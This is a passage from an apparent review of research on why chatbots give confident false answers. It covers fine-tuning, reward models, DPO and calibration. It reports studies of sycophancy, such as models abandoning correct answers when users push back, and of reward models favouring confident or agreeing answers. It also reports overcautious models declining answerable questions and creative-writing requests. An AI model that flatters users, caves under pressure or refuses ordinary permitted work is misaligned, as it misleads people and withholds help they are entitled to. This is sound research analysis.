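where η is the size of the training step, each k is the list of numbers that represents a subject, each u represents an answer, and ū is the average of the answers the model currently predicts. The last factor is large when the two subjects have similar representations. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, while learning the same thing about a code hardly affects Milan.

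The contrast between names and codes is weaker evidence against the habit. A model might learn to invent countries for codes but not for names that look like cities, which would also fit the results for the mixed names. A second experiment is stronger evidence. When the researchers trained only the attention parts, the model saw the same unknown examples but learned just 1% of the new facts, and it still got 93% of the old ones right. Training the model to answer unknown questions did little harm to its recall as long as it didn't learn the new facts.

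Developers can also prevent most of the damage while still teaching the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after one pass over known facts, then added a penalty for moving away from that copy's output probabilities. The model learned almost as many new facts, and accuracy on old ones fell by about 2 points instead of 15.

The damage is smaller in more ordinary tuning. After standard tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and replies, factual accuracy was 7.4 points below its peak during tuning and 2.6 points below the base model's. With the penalty, it ended 3.1 points above the base model's, and the quality of the replies didn't fall.

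### The habit of answering

None of this rules out the habit Schulman described. Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before tuning, so their tests leave out questions the model may never have been able to answer, such as the birthdays of people like Kalai.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Stick to What You Know*. They split the replies in 3,468 volunteer-written conversations into single claims. For each factual claim, they asked the base model, Qwen3 4B, five questions and sampled two answers to each. They counted the claim as known if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. By this test, the model already knew 79% of the factual claims.

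Becker and colleagues then built three tuning sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. In the first set, all the factual claims in the answers were known; in the second, half were; and in the third, none were. They asked the tuned models for short biographies of 500 people. The model tuned on the first set declined 214 of these requests, the second model declined 13, and the third declined 4. Wikipedia supported 51.8% of the claims in the biographies the first model wrote, 39.5% of the second model's claims and 39.1% of the third's.

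All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, and poorer recall is unlikely to make a model refuse less. Most likely, the answers full of unknown claims taught the models to answer regardless of what they knew. The set with half known and half unknown claims did nearly as much harm as the one with no known facts, so it apparently doesn't take many unknown claims. But the experiment used only one base model and a small tuning set, and the answers with only unknown claims were also shorter.

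Some developers already act on this view. For example, Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta matched the tuning examples for its Llama 3 models to what the models had learned in pretraining.

### The price of "I don't know"

Instruction tuning can also teach a model to abstain, as Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment shows, but the model then declines some questions that it could have answered. Gekhman and colleagues measured this effect by replacing the answers to unknown examples with "I don't know". Ordinary tuning on the half-and-half set gave 43 right and 57 wrong answers per 100 questions. With the new replies, the model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, or about 36 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 41 abstentions per 100 questions. The 7 fewer right answers and 35 fewer wrong ones are a net improvement if avoiding an error is more than about a fifth as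 valuable as giving a right answer. Training for longer did not lower accuracy on the answered questions, as it had with ordinary tuning, because the model had no new facts to memorise.

The downside can be greater when answers are longer. The table gives Becker and colleagues' results for the 500 biographies. "Supported" means Wikipedia backs the claim. The last row shows the chat model that Alibaba, Qwen's developer, built from the same base model.

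| Tuning | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Share of claims supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0 |
| Claims with low token probability removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1 |
| Claims the base model couldn't recall removed | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2 |
| Alibaba's own chat model | 243 | 6,100 | 60.5 |

Removing the claims that the base model couldn't recall cut unsupported claims from roughly 9,000 to 2,000, but it also halved the number of supported ones. Removing claims with a low token probability avoided nearly 3,000 unsupported claims and lost almost no supported ones. Alibaba's model declined about as many biographies as the most cautious of the others but made more than twice as many supported claims. It had far more training, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that a model can be cautious without being so uninformative.

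Some of the refusals were mistaken. In one test, half of the questions contained an invented concept and had no answer. Judging by the precision and recall that Becker and colleagues report, their most cautious model declined 79% of these, up from 51% with the original replies, but it also declined 47% of the answerable questions, up from 24%. On a separate test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of them requests for creative writing, where it had no facts to get wrong.

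Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, argue that teaching a model to say "I don't know" only conceals its errors, and they try to repair its knowledge during pretraining instead. Abstaining adds no right answers, but it avoids misleading the reader, and no amount of pretraining will teach a model every fact, such as every person's birthday.

Schulman expected that example replies could teach a model how to express doubt, but that reinforcement learning would have to teach it when to do so. According to The Decoder, he also saw a difficulty with using human feedback for this, because people reward "what's convincing, what sounds right".

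## The view that human preferences reward confidence and agreement

The fifth explanation, which centres on Schulman's worry about human feedback, is that preference training leads chatbots to give answers that sound sure or agree with the user. These are different faults, and they can conflict, as when a chatbot drops a right answer because the user objects. The explanation holds only if raters favour such answers, the reward model learns this preference from their choices, and training passes it on to the chatbot.

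### From choices to rewards

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the results of paired comparisons into scores. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the chance that raters choose A is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a confident wrong one and a hedged right one, and raters pick the wrong one 60% of the time. The fitted reward for the wrong answer is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

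Developers then train the chatbot to earn a high average reward, minus β times its KL divergence from the original chatbot, a measure of how far its output probabilities have moved. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π₀ is the original chatbot's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.1, the odds of the wrong answer rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A chatbot that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time before preference training would give it about 86% of the time afterwards.

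The same arithmetic magnifies a small preference for the truth. If raters picked the right answer 55% of the time, the odds of the wrong one would fall about sevenfold. The direction of even a slight preference among raters therefore matters a great deal.

The example is idealised. Real prompts have countless possible answers, a reward model trained on a limited number of choices reproduces those choices imperfectly, and training stops before reaching the exact solution. The result also depends heavily on β. At β = 1, the odds of the wrong answer would rise only 1.5-fold.

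Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend this analysis to any number of answers. They divide the answers to a user with a false belief into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let p be the original chatbot's probability of agreeing, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(r/β) over the agreeing and the correcting answers. (Their own β is the inverse of the one used here.) Training changes the probability of agreeing by

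$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

If p is zero, this change is zero too, so preference training can amplify existing agreement but can't create it. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a chatbot with firm knowledge of its own is nearly immune. That depends on how firm the knowledge is. In the two-answer example, a wrong answer that started with a probability of one in a thousand would still end up above 5%. The exponential also gives most weight to the highest rewards, so a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can increase agreement even when corrections score better on average.

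### What raters choose

Assertive wording can hide errors from raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and told them to be either authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers, who couldn't see these instructions, marked factual errors in the text, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed some errors, and missed more when the text was assertive. They also marked more errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although by the researchers' count the cautious answers had fewer, apparently because they were shorter and claimed less.

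Assertive answers also got higher scores for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues leave open whether raters liked the assertiveness or whether good answers seemed more assertive. In a separate analysis, they found that refusing to answer lowered the overall score far more than getting a fact wrong, so training on such scores would favour guessing over refusing.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied raters' choices that developers had used in training. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset published by Anthropic and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more authoritative or closer to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs was always among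 the strongest predictors, though authoritativeness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

No single feature changed the chance of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. But under the idealised formula with β = 0.1, even a 56% preference multiplies the odds about elevenfold. The formula would magnify the effect of truthfulness in the same way, so whether training favours an unwelcome truth depends on whether the preference for truthfulness is stronger than the preference for agreement.

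Sharma and colleagues tested that conflict by writing prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. For each misconception, they compared two answers, a convincing one that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair. The crowdworkers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The agreeing answers were unusually strong because the researchers had used a preference model (another name for a reward model) to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

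These crowdworkers were also not the users who held the false belief. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that the bias would be worse if the person who wrote the prompt also judged the answers, because the judge would then hold the misconception.

Raters seem to have a small bias against doubt, but no preference for emphasis. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found expressions of doubt in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones across four preference datasets, and raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), although Zhou and colleagues had expected raters to favour them. The result for doubt may not be entirely a bias, because the study didn't take account of whether the answers were right, and some hedged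 answers may have been rejected for being wrong.

### What reward models score

A reward model can turn this slight dislike of doubt into a heavy penalty. Zhou and colleagues used a public reward model to score differently phrased answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged answers implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. The raters whose choices trained this reward model were far less one-sided. The comparison is rough, because the scores are averages for one narrow kind of question, but it suggests that some of the bias arises in the reward model itself.

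Training on these scores would produce plain statements more than emphatic ones, and Rathi and colleagues found that people rely most on plain ones.

Reward models also favour high stated confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a random confidence score to answers from a standard test of reward models. When two answers were identical except for this score, the reward models consistently rated the one with a score from 7 to 10 higher than the one with a score from 0 to 3, even when the test labelled the answer as the worse of a pair. Raters can't have taught them this directly, because preference datasets rarely include such scores. The reward models may have generalised from ordinary expressions of doubt.

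Leng and colleagues then compared chatbots before and after preference training. On a set of common-sense questions, the instruction-tuned versions stated a range of confidence levels, while the versions trained with DPO or PPO (an algorithm often used for RLHF) nearly always stated high confidence. This comparison alone doesn't prove that the reward model was responsible.

A further experiment gives stronger evidence of the cause. The researchers retrained a reward model to prefer high stated confidence on chosen answers and low stated confidence on rejected ones, then used it to train a chatbot based on Llama 3 8B. On a set of maths problems, the chatbot's calibration error was 6.44 points lower than after ordinary PPO, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. Another chatbot, trained on the same prompts but with the old reward model, was less well calibrated, so the improvement came at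 least partly from the rewards. But because the method uses preference labels rather than checked facts, the retrained reward model learns to favour high confidence in a false answer if that answer is the preferred one.

The evidence on agreement with users is more mixed. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the chatbot's, and sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30 to 40% of the prompts, so they favoured the correction on most. The researchers then drew several answers from an instruction-tuned chatbot and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more answers made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. This matches the theory, although the scored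 answers came from models told to agree or to correct, and a chatbot without those instructions might write different ones.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. In the notation used here, this penalty is β ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. If the confident wrong answer in the 60% example also agreed with the user, the penalty would equal the reward gap, 0.41. In practice, agreement can be hard to detect because it may be only implicit in the user's belief and the chatbot's answer. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this exact correction, but they cite earlier work in which a cruder penalty reduced sycophancy.

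### Is the reward indifferent to truth?

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) makes a philosophical argument for this view, based on Harry Frankfurt's distinction in *On Bullshit* between the liar, who must keep track of the truth to hide it, and the bullshitter, who doesn't care what is true. DeVilling argues that RLHF builds this indifference into chatbots, without any need for an intention to deceive, because the reward depends on the impression an answer makes and not on the evidence for it.

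DeVilling also argues that better calibration wouldn't solve the problem, because a well-calibrated model can still state its guesses as plain facts, as with the unknown birthdays. He proposes rewarding answers whose wording is as confident as the evidence allows, so that the ratio of confidence to evidential support is close to 1. He concedes that nobody yet has a good way to measure that support.

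The point about calibration is sound, but the studies DeVilling cites give less support to his claim that raters consistently prefer assertive text to hedged text. His main source is a 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues on training models to summarise. A summary restates a text the rater has been given, so rating one is at best an indirect test of how raters treat doubt about facts. In another cited study, evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to doctors', but as DeVilling notes, the study didn't assess accuracy, so it can't show that people chose style over truth.

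DeVilling's other examples, which include invented legal cases and the falsehoods in TruthfulQA, show models giving false answers, not raters rewarding them. The GPT-3 models that produced the original TruthfulQA results had never been through preference training. The studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Hosking and colleagues, which he doesn't cite, support him better. But the finding that raters favour truthful answers when other things are equal contradicts his stronger claim that truth has no effect on the reward.

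An early success of RLHF also counts against that claim. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on example replies and then on human preferences, gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). On tasks that rely on a supplied text, such as summarising, it made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

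Defenders of the view can point out that these figures compare InstructGPT with GPT-3, not with the version trained by instruction tuning alone, so they don't isolate the effect of human preferences. Raters can also check a summary against its source more easily than they can check somebody's birthday. But InstructGPT still gave "long hedging answers to simple questions", which would be surprising if preference training had simply removed expressions of doubt.

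### Where sycophancy comes from

Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five chatbots they tested in 2023. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020. When the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions after such a challenge. The researchers found little difference when they considered only answers in which the chatbots had stated at least 95% confidence.

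In one of DeVilling's examples, a chatbot invents the current time in Tokyo and then, when the user questions it, admits that it has no clock. DeVilling treats the admission as belated honesty, but a chatbot that gives way to nearly every challenge would also have apologised for a correct answer.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that was excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. This fits the idea that preference training causes sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that attributes a regression in behaviour to giving short-term preference signals too much weight.

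The experimental evidence is more mixed. During Anthropic's reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy at the start of that stage, so earlier training must have contributed. When they used Claude 2's preference model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model, some forms of sycophancy decreased.

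Researchers also disagree about whether base models are sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with a user's stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023 a blogger known as nostalgebraist repeated one of their tests on OpenAI's models and found little or no sycophancy in the base models, while only the later, instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

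Yao and colleagues argue that the usual measure, how often a model changes its answer, mixes the model's lead with the push of the user's suggestion. The lead is the log-odds of the model's own answer over the suggested one, and the push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If a suggestion has a push of 2, a model that initially gives its own answer a probability of 0.90 and the suggested one 0.05 has a lead of ln 18, or 2.89, and keeps its answer. A model with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 has a lead of only 0.69 and switches, although the suggestion moved both models equally.

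They measured both quantities in 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished chatbots, using multiple-choice questions. A suggestion placed before the question, such as "I think the answer is B", pushed even the base models towards B. A professor's opinion moved them more than that of a stranger described as unreliable. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the finished chatbots ranked such sources in the same order as their base models did.

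Giving way in conversation followed a different pattern. After "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their right answers. Every later version dropped more of them than its base model did, and the finished chatbots gave up between 6 and 52% of even the answers they had held most firmly. (One base model is missing from this comparison because it stopped answering with a letter.)

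This behaviour had already appeared after instruction tuning, before any preference training. DPO then reduced it in the Tülu 3 models, while in the OLMo 2 models it increased at every stage. Preference training is therefore not necessary for this kind of sycophancy, and can either reduce or increase it. The experiment doesn't show which part of the training data matters, and it covers mainly small models that answered with a single letter.

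Yao and colleagues think that many earlier studies disagreed because they measured one of these behaviours or the other. That can't fully explain why Perez and nostalgebraist disagreed, because they used the same kind of test on different base models. The small size of the effect may help explain their disagreement. In Yao and colleagues' base models, a user's opinion pushed the model only about one unit more than a sentence that merely mentioned the same option, so whether it changed any answers would depend on how large the leads were.

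There may be more than two kinds of sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed kinds in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier using only the text of the answers identified the kind 57.8% of the time, but all three kinds were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity from layer 14 onwards. A penalty that reduces one kind might therefore not reduce the others. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers measure sycophancy in five main ways, none of which includes asking people whether they perceive the answers as sycophantic.

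In longer conversations, researchers at the University of Arizona exposed seven models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, to repeated false statements and increasingly argumentative prompts. According to University of Arizona News' *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. Some models accepted a false statement at one point in the conversation and rejected it at another. The researchers ranked DeepSeek-R1 as the easiest to persuade, but mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that they couldn't reliably interpret.

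The Arizona team didn't compare versions of a model before and after preference training, so their results can't show that human feedback caused any of this. All seven models were more susceptible on obscure topics, which suggests that missing knowledge also contributes. A model that has read little about a topic probably favors the right answer only slightly, so weak pressure from the user is enough to change its answer.

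## Which training stage makes wrong answers confident

The explanations so far predict that confident false answers first appear at different stages of training. If models mainly repeat popular myths, a base model should already give those myths high probability. If training on human preferences causes the problem, high-confidence errors should stay rare until that training begins. Researchers can test these predictions by asking the same questions of checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved after each stage of training.

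An early example is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plotted the model's calibration before and after post-training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, cite it as evidence that base models are well calibrated, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) cites it for overconfidence after reinforcement learning. But OpenAI never released the checkpoints, so outsiders couldn't work out which stage was responsible. More recent studies use open models.

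### Before and after post-training

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang et al., September 2026) tested five base models, and the chat models their developers built from them, on 22,267 short factual questions. PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects, supplied 12,509 of the questions, and the rest came from the quiz collection TriviaQA. The table shows the number of high-confidence errors. The last two columns, calculated from the same results, give the error rate among all answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95.

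| Model | Errors, base | Errors, chat | Wrong above 0.95, base (%) | Wrong above 0.95, chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4 | 25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3 | 11 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3 | 11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4 | 23 |

Post-training increased high-confidence errors 10- to 35-fold. The base models also made many mistakes, but nearly always with a lower probability. If average token probability accurately estimated the chance of being right, at most 5% of answers with an average above 0.95 would be wrong. All five base models met that standard, but none of the chat models did.

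Two annotators checked 500 of the errors and confirmed that 493 were real. Mistral's chat model named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with a probability of 0.992, and Qwen3-8B gave Saskatoon instead of Regina as the capital of Saskatchewan with a probability of 0.987.

These confident wrong answers were also hard to detect afterwards. Among answers with confidence above 0.95, agreement between ten samples distinguished right from wrong barely better than chance (AUROC 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen). Huang and colleagues tried five remedies that need no retraining, and none removed more than 8.3% of the errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers. One remedy was to ask the model to review its answer and say "I do not know" if it was unsure. With this prompt, a Tülu 3 model trained with DPO withdrew almost all its wrong answers, but also 98% of its right ones.

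The size of the increase is less certain than its direction because the paper's figures conflict. The main results show a 35-fold rise for Qwen3-8B, from 50 errors to 1,768, but a breakdown by question set shows a tenfold rise, from 92 to 924. The two sets of figures also conflict on whether post-training made the models more accurate. Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% in the main results but rises from about 36% to 48% in the breakdown, and the other models that appear in both show the same contradiction. If accuracy fell, some of the confident errors replaced right answers, whereas if it rose, more of them were probably old mistakes that the model now made with greater confidence.

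### The prompt's share

Chat models, unlike base models, normally receive questions inside a chat template, a fixed format that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Some of the difference could therefore come from the prompt rather than from training. To separate the two, Huang and colleagues also gave three chat models a bare prompt containing only "Q:", the question and "A:". They conclude that changes in the models' weights account for most of the overconfidence.

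| Model | Errors, base | Errors, chat model with bare prompt | Errors, chat model with template | Weights' share of added errors (%) | Same share on a log scale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 51 | 80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 15 | 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 34 | 61 |

Whether the conclusion holds depends on whether the increase is measured by the number of errors added or by how many times they multiplied. For Llama, the new weights added 90 errors and the template another 529, so the weights account for only 15% of the added errors. But the weights multiplied the errors by 6.0 and the template multiplied them again by 5.9, so their effects are about equal on a log scale, which treats equal multiples as equal steps. On that scale, the weights account for half or more of the increase in all three models, but by number of errors they account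 for slightly more than half in Mistral and less than half in the other two.

A difference in prompts also weakens the comparison. Huang and colleagues describe the bare prompt as identical to the base model's, but their appendix shows that the base models were also given an instruction to reply with only the name and two solved examples, one about the author of *1984* and one about the capital of France. Removing these could raise or lower a chat model's confidence, for instance by making it answer in full sentences. Kim and Kang greatly changed the probability of a fixed answer by changing the prompt, so a better test would give the base model and the chat model exactly the same text.

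Even so, a chat model with a bare prompt made 4 to 14 times as many high-confidence errors as its base model, so the template probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Four checkpoints of one model

Huang and colleagues compared the stages of post-training using the published Tülu 3 checkpoints, which are based on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked all four versions the same 22,267 questions so that they could separate the effects of the stages, which a comparison of only base and chat models would combine.

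| Checkpoint | High-confidence errors | High-confidence right answers (% of questions) | Wrong above 0.95 (%) | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 6.49 | 4.2 | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 258 | 13.25 | 8.0 | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 21.29 | 11.6 | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 24.62 | 13.5 | 1.94 |

The last column measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens of the answer, and it falls at every stage. High-confidence errors rise at every stage, ending at about 13.5 times the base model's number. (Huang and colleagues give 13.7, which comes from rounded percentages.)

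Confident right answers also became much more common, so the increase in confident wrong answers has two parts. The final model gave about 4.2 times as many answers above the threshold as the base model did, and those answers were about 3.2 times as likely to be wrong. The first change would be welcome on its own, since users want a model to be confident when it is right. The second is the loss of reliability, and it is much smaller than the total increase.

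At each successive stage, a larger share of the newly high-confidence answers was wrong. SFT added a net total of about 1,700 high-confidence answers, of which 11% were wrong. The error rate was 17% for the answers DPO added and 24% for those RLVR added.

The ladder results don't single out one stage as the cause. DPO added the most errors (363, compared with 195 for SFT and 231 for RLVR), but SFT multiplied them by the largest factor (4.1, compared with 2.4 for DPO and 1.4 for RLVR). Each stage also started from the previous stage's model, so the results can't show what DPO or RLVR would do if applied directly to a base model.

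Answer length also has a small effect. In a name, the first token usually determines which person or place is meant, and the remaining tokens are then nearly certain. If only the first of T tokens is uncertain, the average reaches 0.95 once that token has a probability of 0.95 to the power T. Wrong answers averaged 2.6 tokens in the base model and 3.5 after DPO, so the first token needed a probability of about 0.88 and 0.84 respectively. The later models could therefore pass the threshold slightly more easily, but hardly enough to explain a tenfold difference.

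Token probability also depends on phrasing, which is a larger problem. A base model that consistently gives Paris as the capital of France might still divide its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris". If instruction tuning teaches it to reply with only the name, the probability of "Paris" rises, although the model is no more likely to choose Paris over another city. The probability of a wrong answer would rise in the same way.

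### Calibration of meaning

Researchers can remove the effect of phrasing by measuring a model's confidence in the meaning of an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and, like Farquhar and colleagues, grouped them by meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group's answer was right. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right on 70% of the questions for which its largest group holds 70% of the answers.

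Nothing in pretraining asks for this directly, but Nakkiran and colleagues give a reason to expect it. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite answer to questions of a certain kind, and the favourite is right only 60% of the time. Counting just the choice between the favourite and everything else, its average penalty is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.7+0.4\ln 0.3)\approx 0.696$$

Lowering the model's confidence to 60% would cut the penalty to 0.673. Pretraining should produce this easy improvement, much as Kalai and colleagues argue for their own measure of miscalibration. But the model can make the correction only if it can estimate, before writing the first word, how likely it is to reach each answer. SFT uses the same penalty, so it might preserve calibration. DPO, RLHF and RLVR optimize other objectives, which give no reason to expect calibration to be preserved.

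In more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they replied with a word or a sentence. Many of the chat models weren't, and most of those were overconfident. The method counts "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" as one answer, so phrasing can't explain the difference between base and chat models. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, so their good calibration doesn't depend on how much they know.

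The theory covers only questions that resemble the training text, and Nakkiran and colleagues note that it is consistent with poor calibration on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Base models also lost their calibration and became underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems step by step, apparently because they couldn't predict the result beforehand. Their most frequent answer to easy problems was nearly always right, but too many of the 50 attempts produced a different answer.

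Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the version with SFT were better calibrated than the version with SFT and DPO. This points to preference training more clearly than the Tülu 3 results, in which errors had already quadrupled after SFT.

Huang and colleagues tested a similar series, which ends in a chatbot called Zephyr, but their counts are hard to use. The base model made 186 high-confidence errors, the SFT version 13 and the DPO version 655. The SFT version answered in whole sentences, and ordinary words with several alternatives lowered its average token probability. When the threshold was lowered from 0.95 to 0.80, it made 1,473 errors and the base model 1,341. Length can also inflate the DPO version's count. Its wrong answers averaged 41 tokens, so a single doubtful token could have a probability of only 0.12 without bringing the average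 below 0.95. Huang and colleagues offer first-token entropy as a check that doesn't depend on length, and it fell from 3.15 to 1.98 after SFT and to 0.70 after DPO. But the first token of a whole sentence may be "The", and its entropy doesn't show whether the model is sure of the name.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) tested the same Zephyr series differently, drawing ten answers to each of 200 questions. All ten answers fell into one group on 0% of questions for the base model, 1.5% for the SFT version and 4.0% for the DPO version. The paper concludes that DPO is the main cause of the narrowing, but the difference between SFT and DPO is only three questions versus eight. The average number of groups fell by nearly the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01.

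Whether SFT or DPO has the larger effect can also depend on the size of the model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of likely next tokens, while OLMo-2 models wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that answers to open-ended requests were already very similar after SFT.

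These studies all find that post-training narrows what a model is likely to write, and that both SFT and preference training contribute. They differ on which contributes more, which seems to depend on the model, the training data and the measure. Narrowing is different from overconfidence, since a model may drop wrong answers as well as right ones, and a request for a story has no right answer.

### Why preference training can widen the lead

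DPO works on pairs of answers to the same prompt x, of which raters preferred y_w and rejected y_l. The penalty for each pair is

$$-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before DPO, β is the same setting as in RLHF, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The margin Δ starts at zero and grows as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. The slope of the penalty with respect to Δ is

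$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

which is negative for every finite Δ. However wide the margin, widening it further always lowers the penalty. Huang and colleagues argue that this is dangerous for facts the model never learned. The original model gives both answers about the same low probability, and DPO keeps pushing them apart although the model has no grounds for favouring either. If raters also lean towards assertive answers, the push will often favour a confident guess.

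The mathematics is correct, but the push to widen the margin weakens quickly as Δ grows, even though it never reaches zero. With β at 0.1, the slope of the penalty is −0.05 at the start and about −0.0007 once Δ reaches 50, and developers stop training while Δ is still far from infinite. The margin has no limit only because each pair has a single judgment. If raters had judged the same pair many times and preferred one answer in 60% of cases, the penalty would be lowest at a Δ of ln(1.5)/0.1, or about 4.

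A wide margin doesn't require high confidence either, because the model can widen it by making the rejected answer rarer while the preferred one stays as unlikely as before. The SFT penalty also keeps falling until the probability of the example reply reaches 1. Huang and colleagues respond that people phrase things in many ways, so the examples limit how sure a model can become. That is true of conversation, but less true of a quiz question with one short answer.

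Their remedy puts a ceiling on βΔ, beyond which a pair has no further effect on training. The ceiling is

$$M = 3.8\,e^{-H/\ln|V|}$$

where H is the original model's entropy over the first token and |V| is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. It is 3.8 when the original model is certain and about 1.4 when it has no idea, so the model can't move as far on prompts where it was unsure.

Huang and colleagues tested this on Mistral's chat model, which made 1,615 high-confidence errors before further training. The table shows the results as they repeated DPO on the same 3,000 preference pairs.

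| Passes over the pairs | Errors, standard DPO | Errors, with ceiling | Accuracy, standard DPO (%) | Accuracy, with ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8 | 47.5 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9 | 47.6 |

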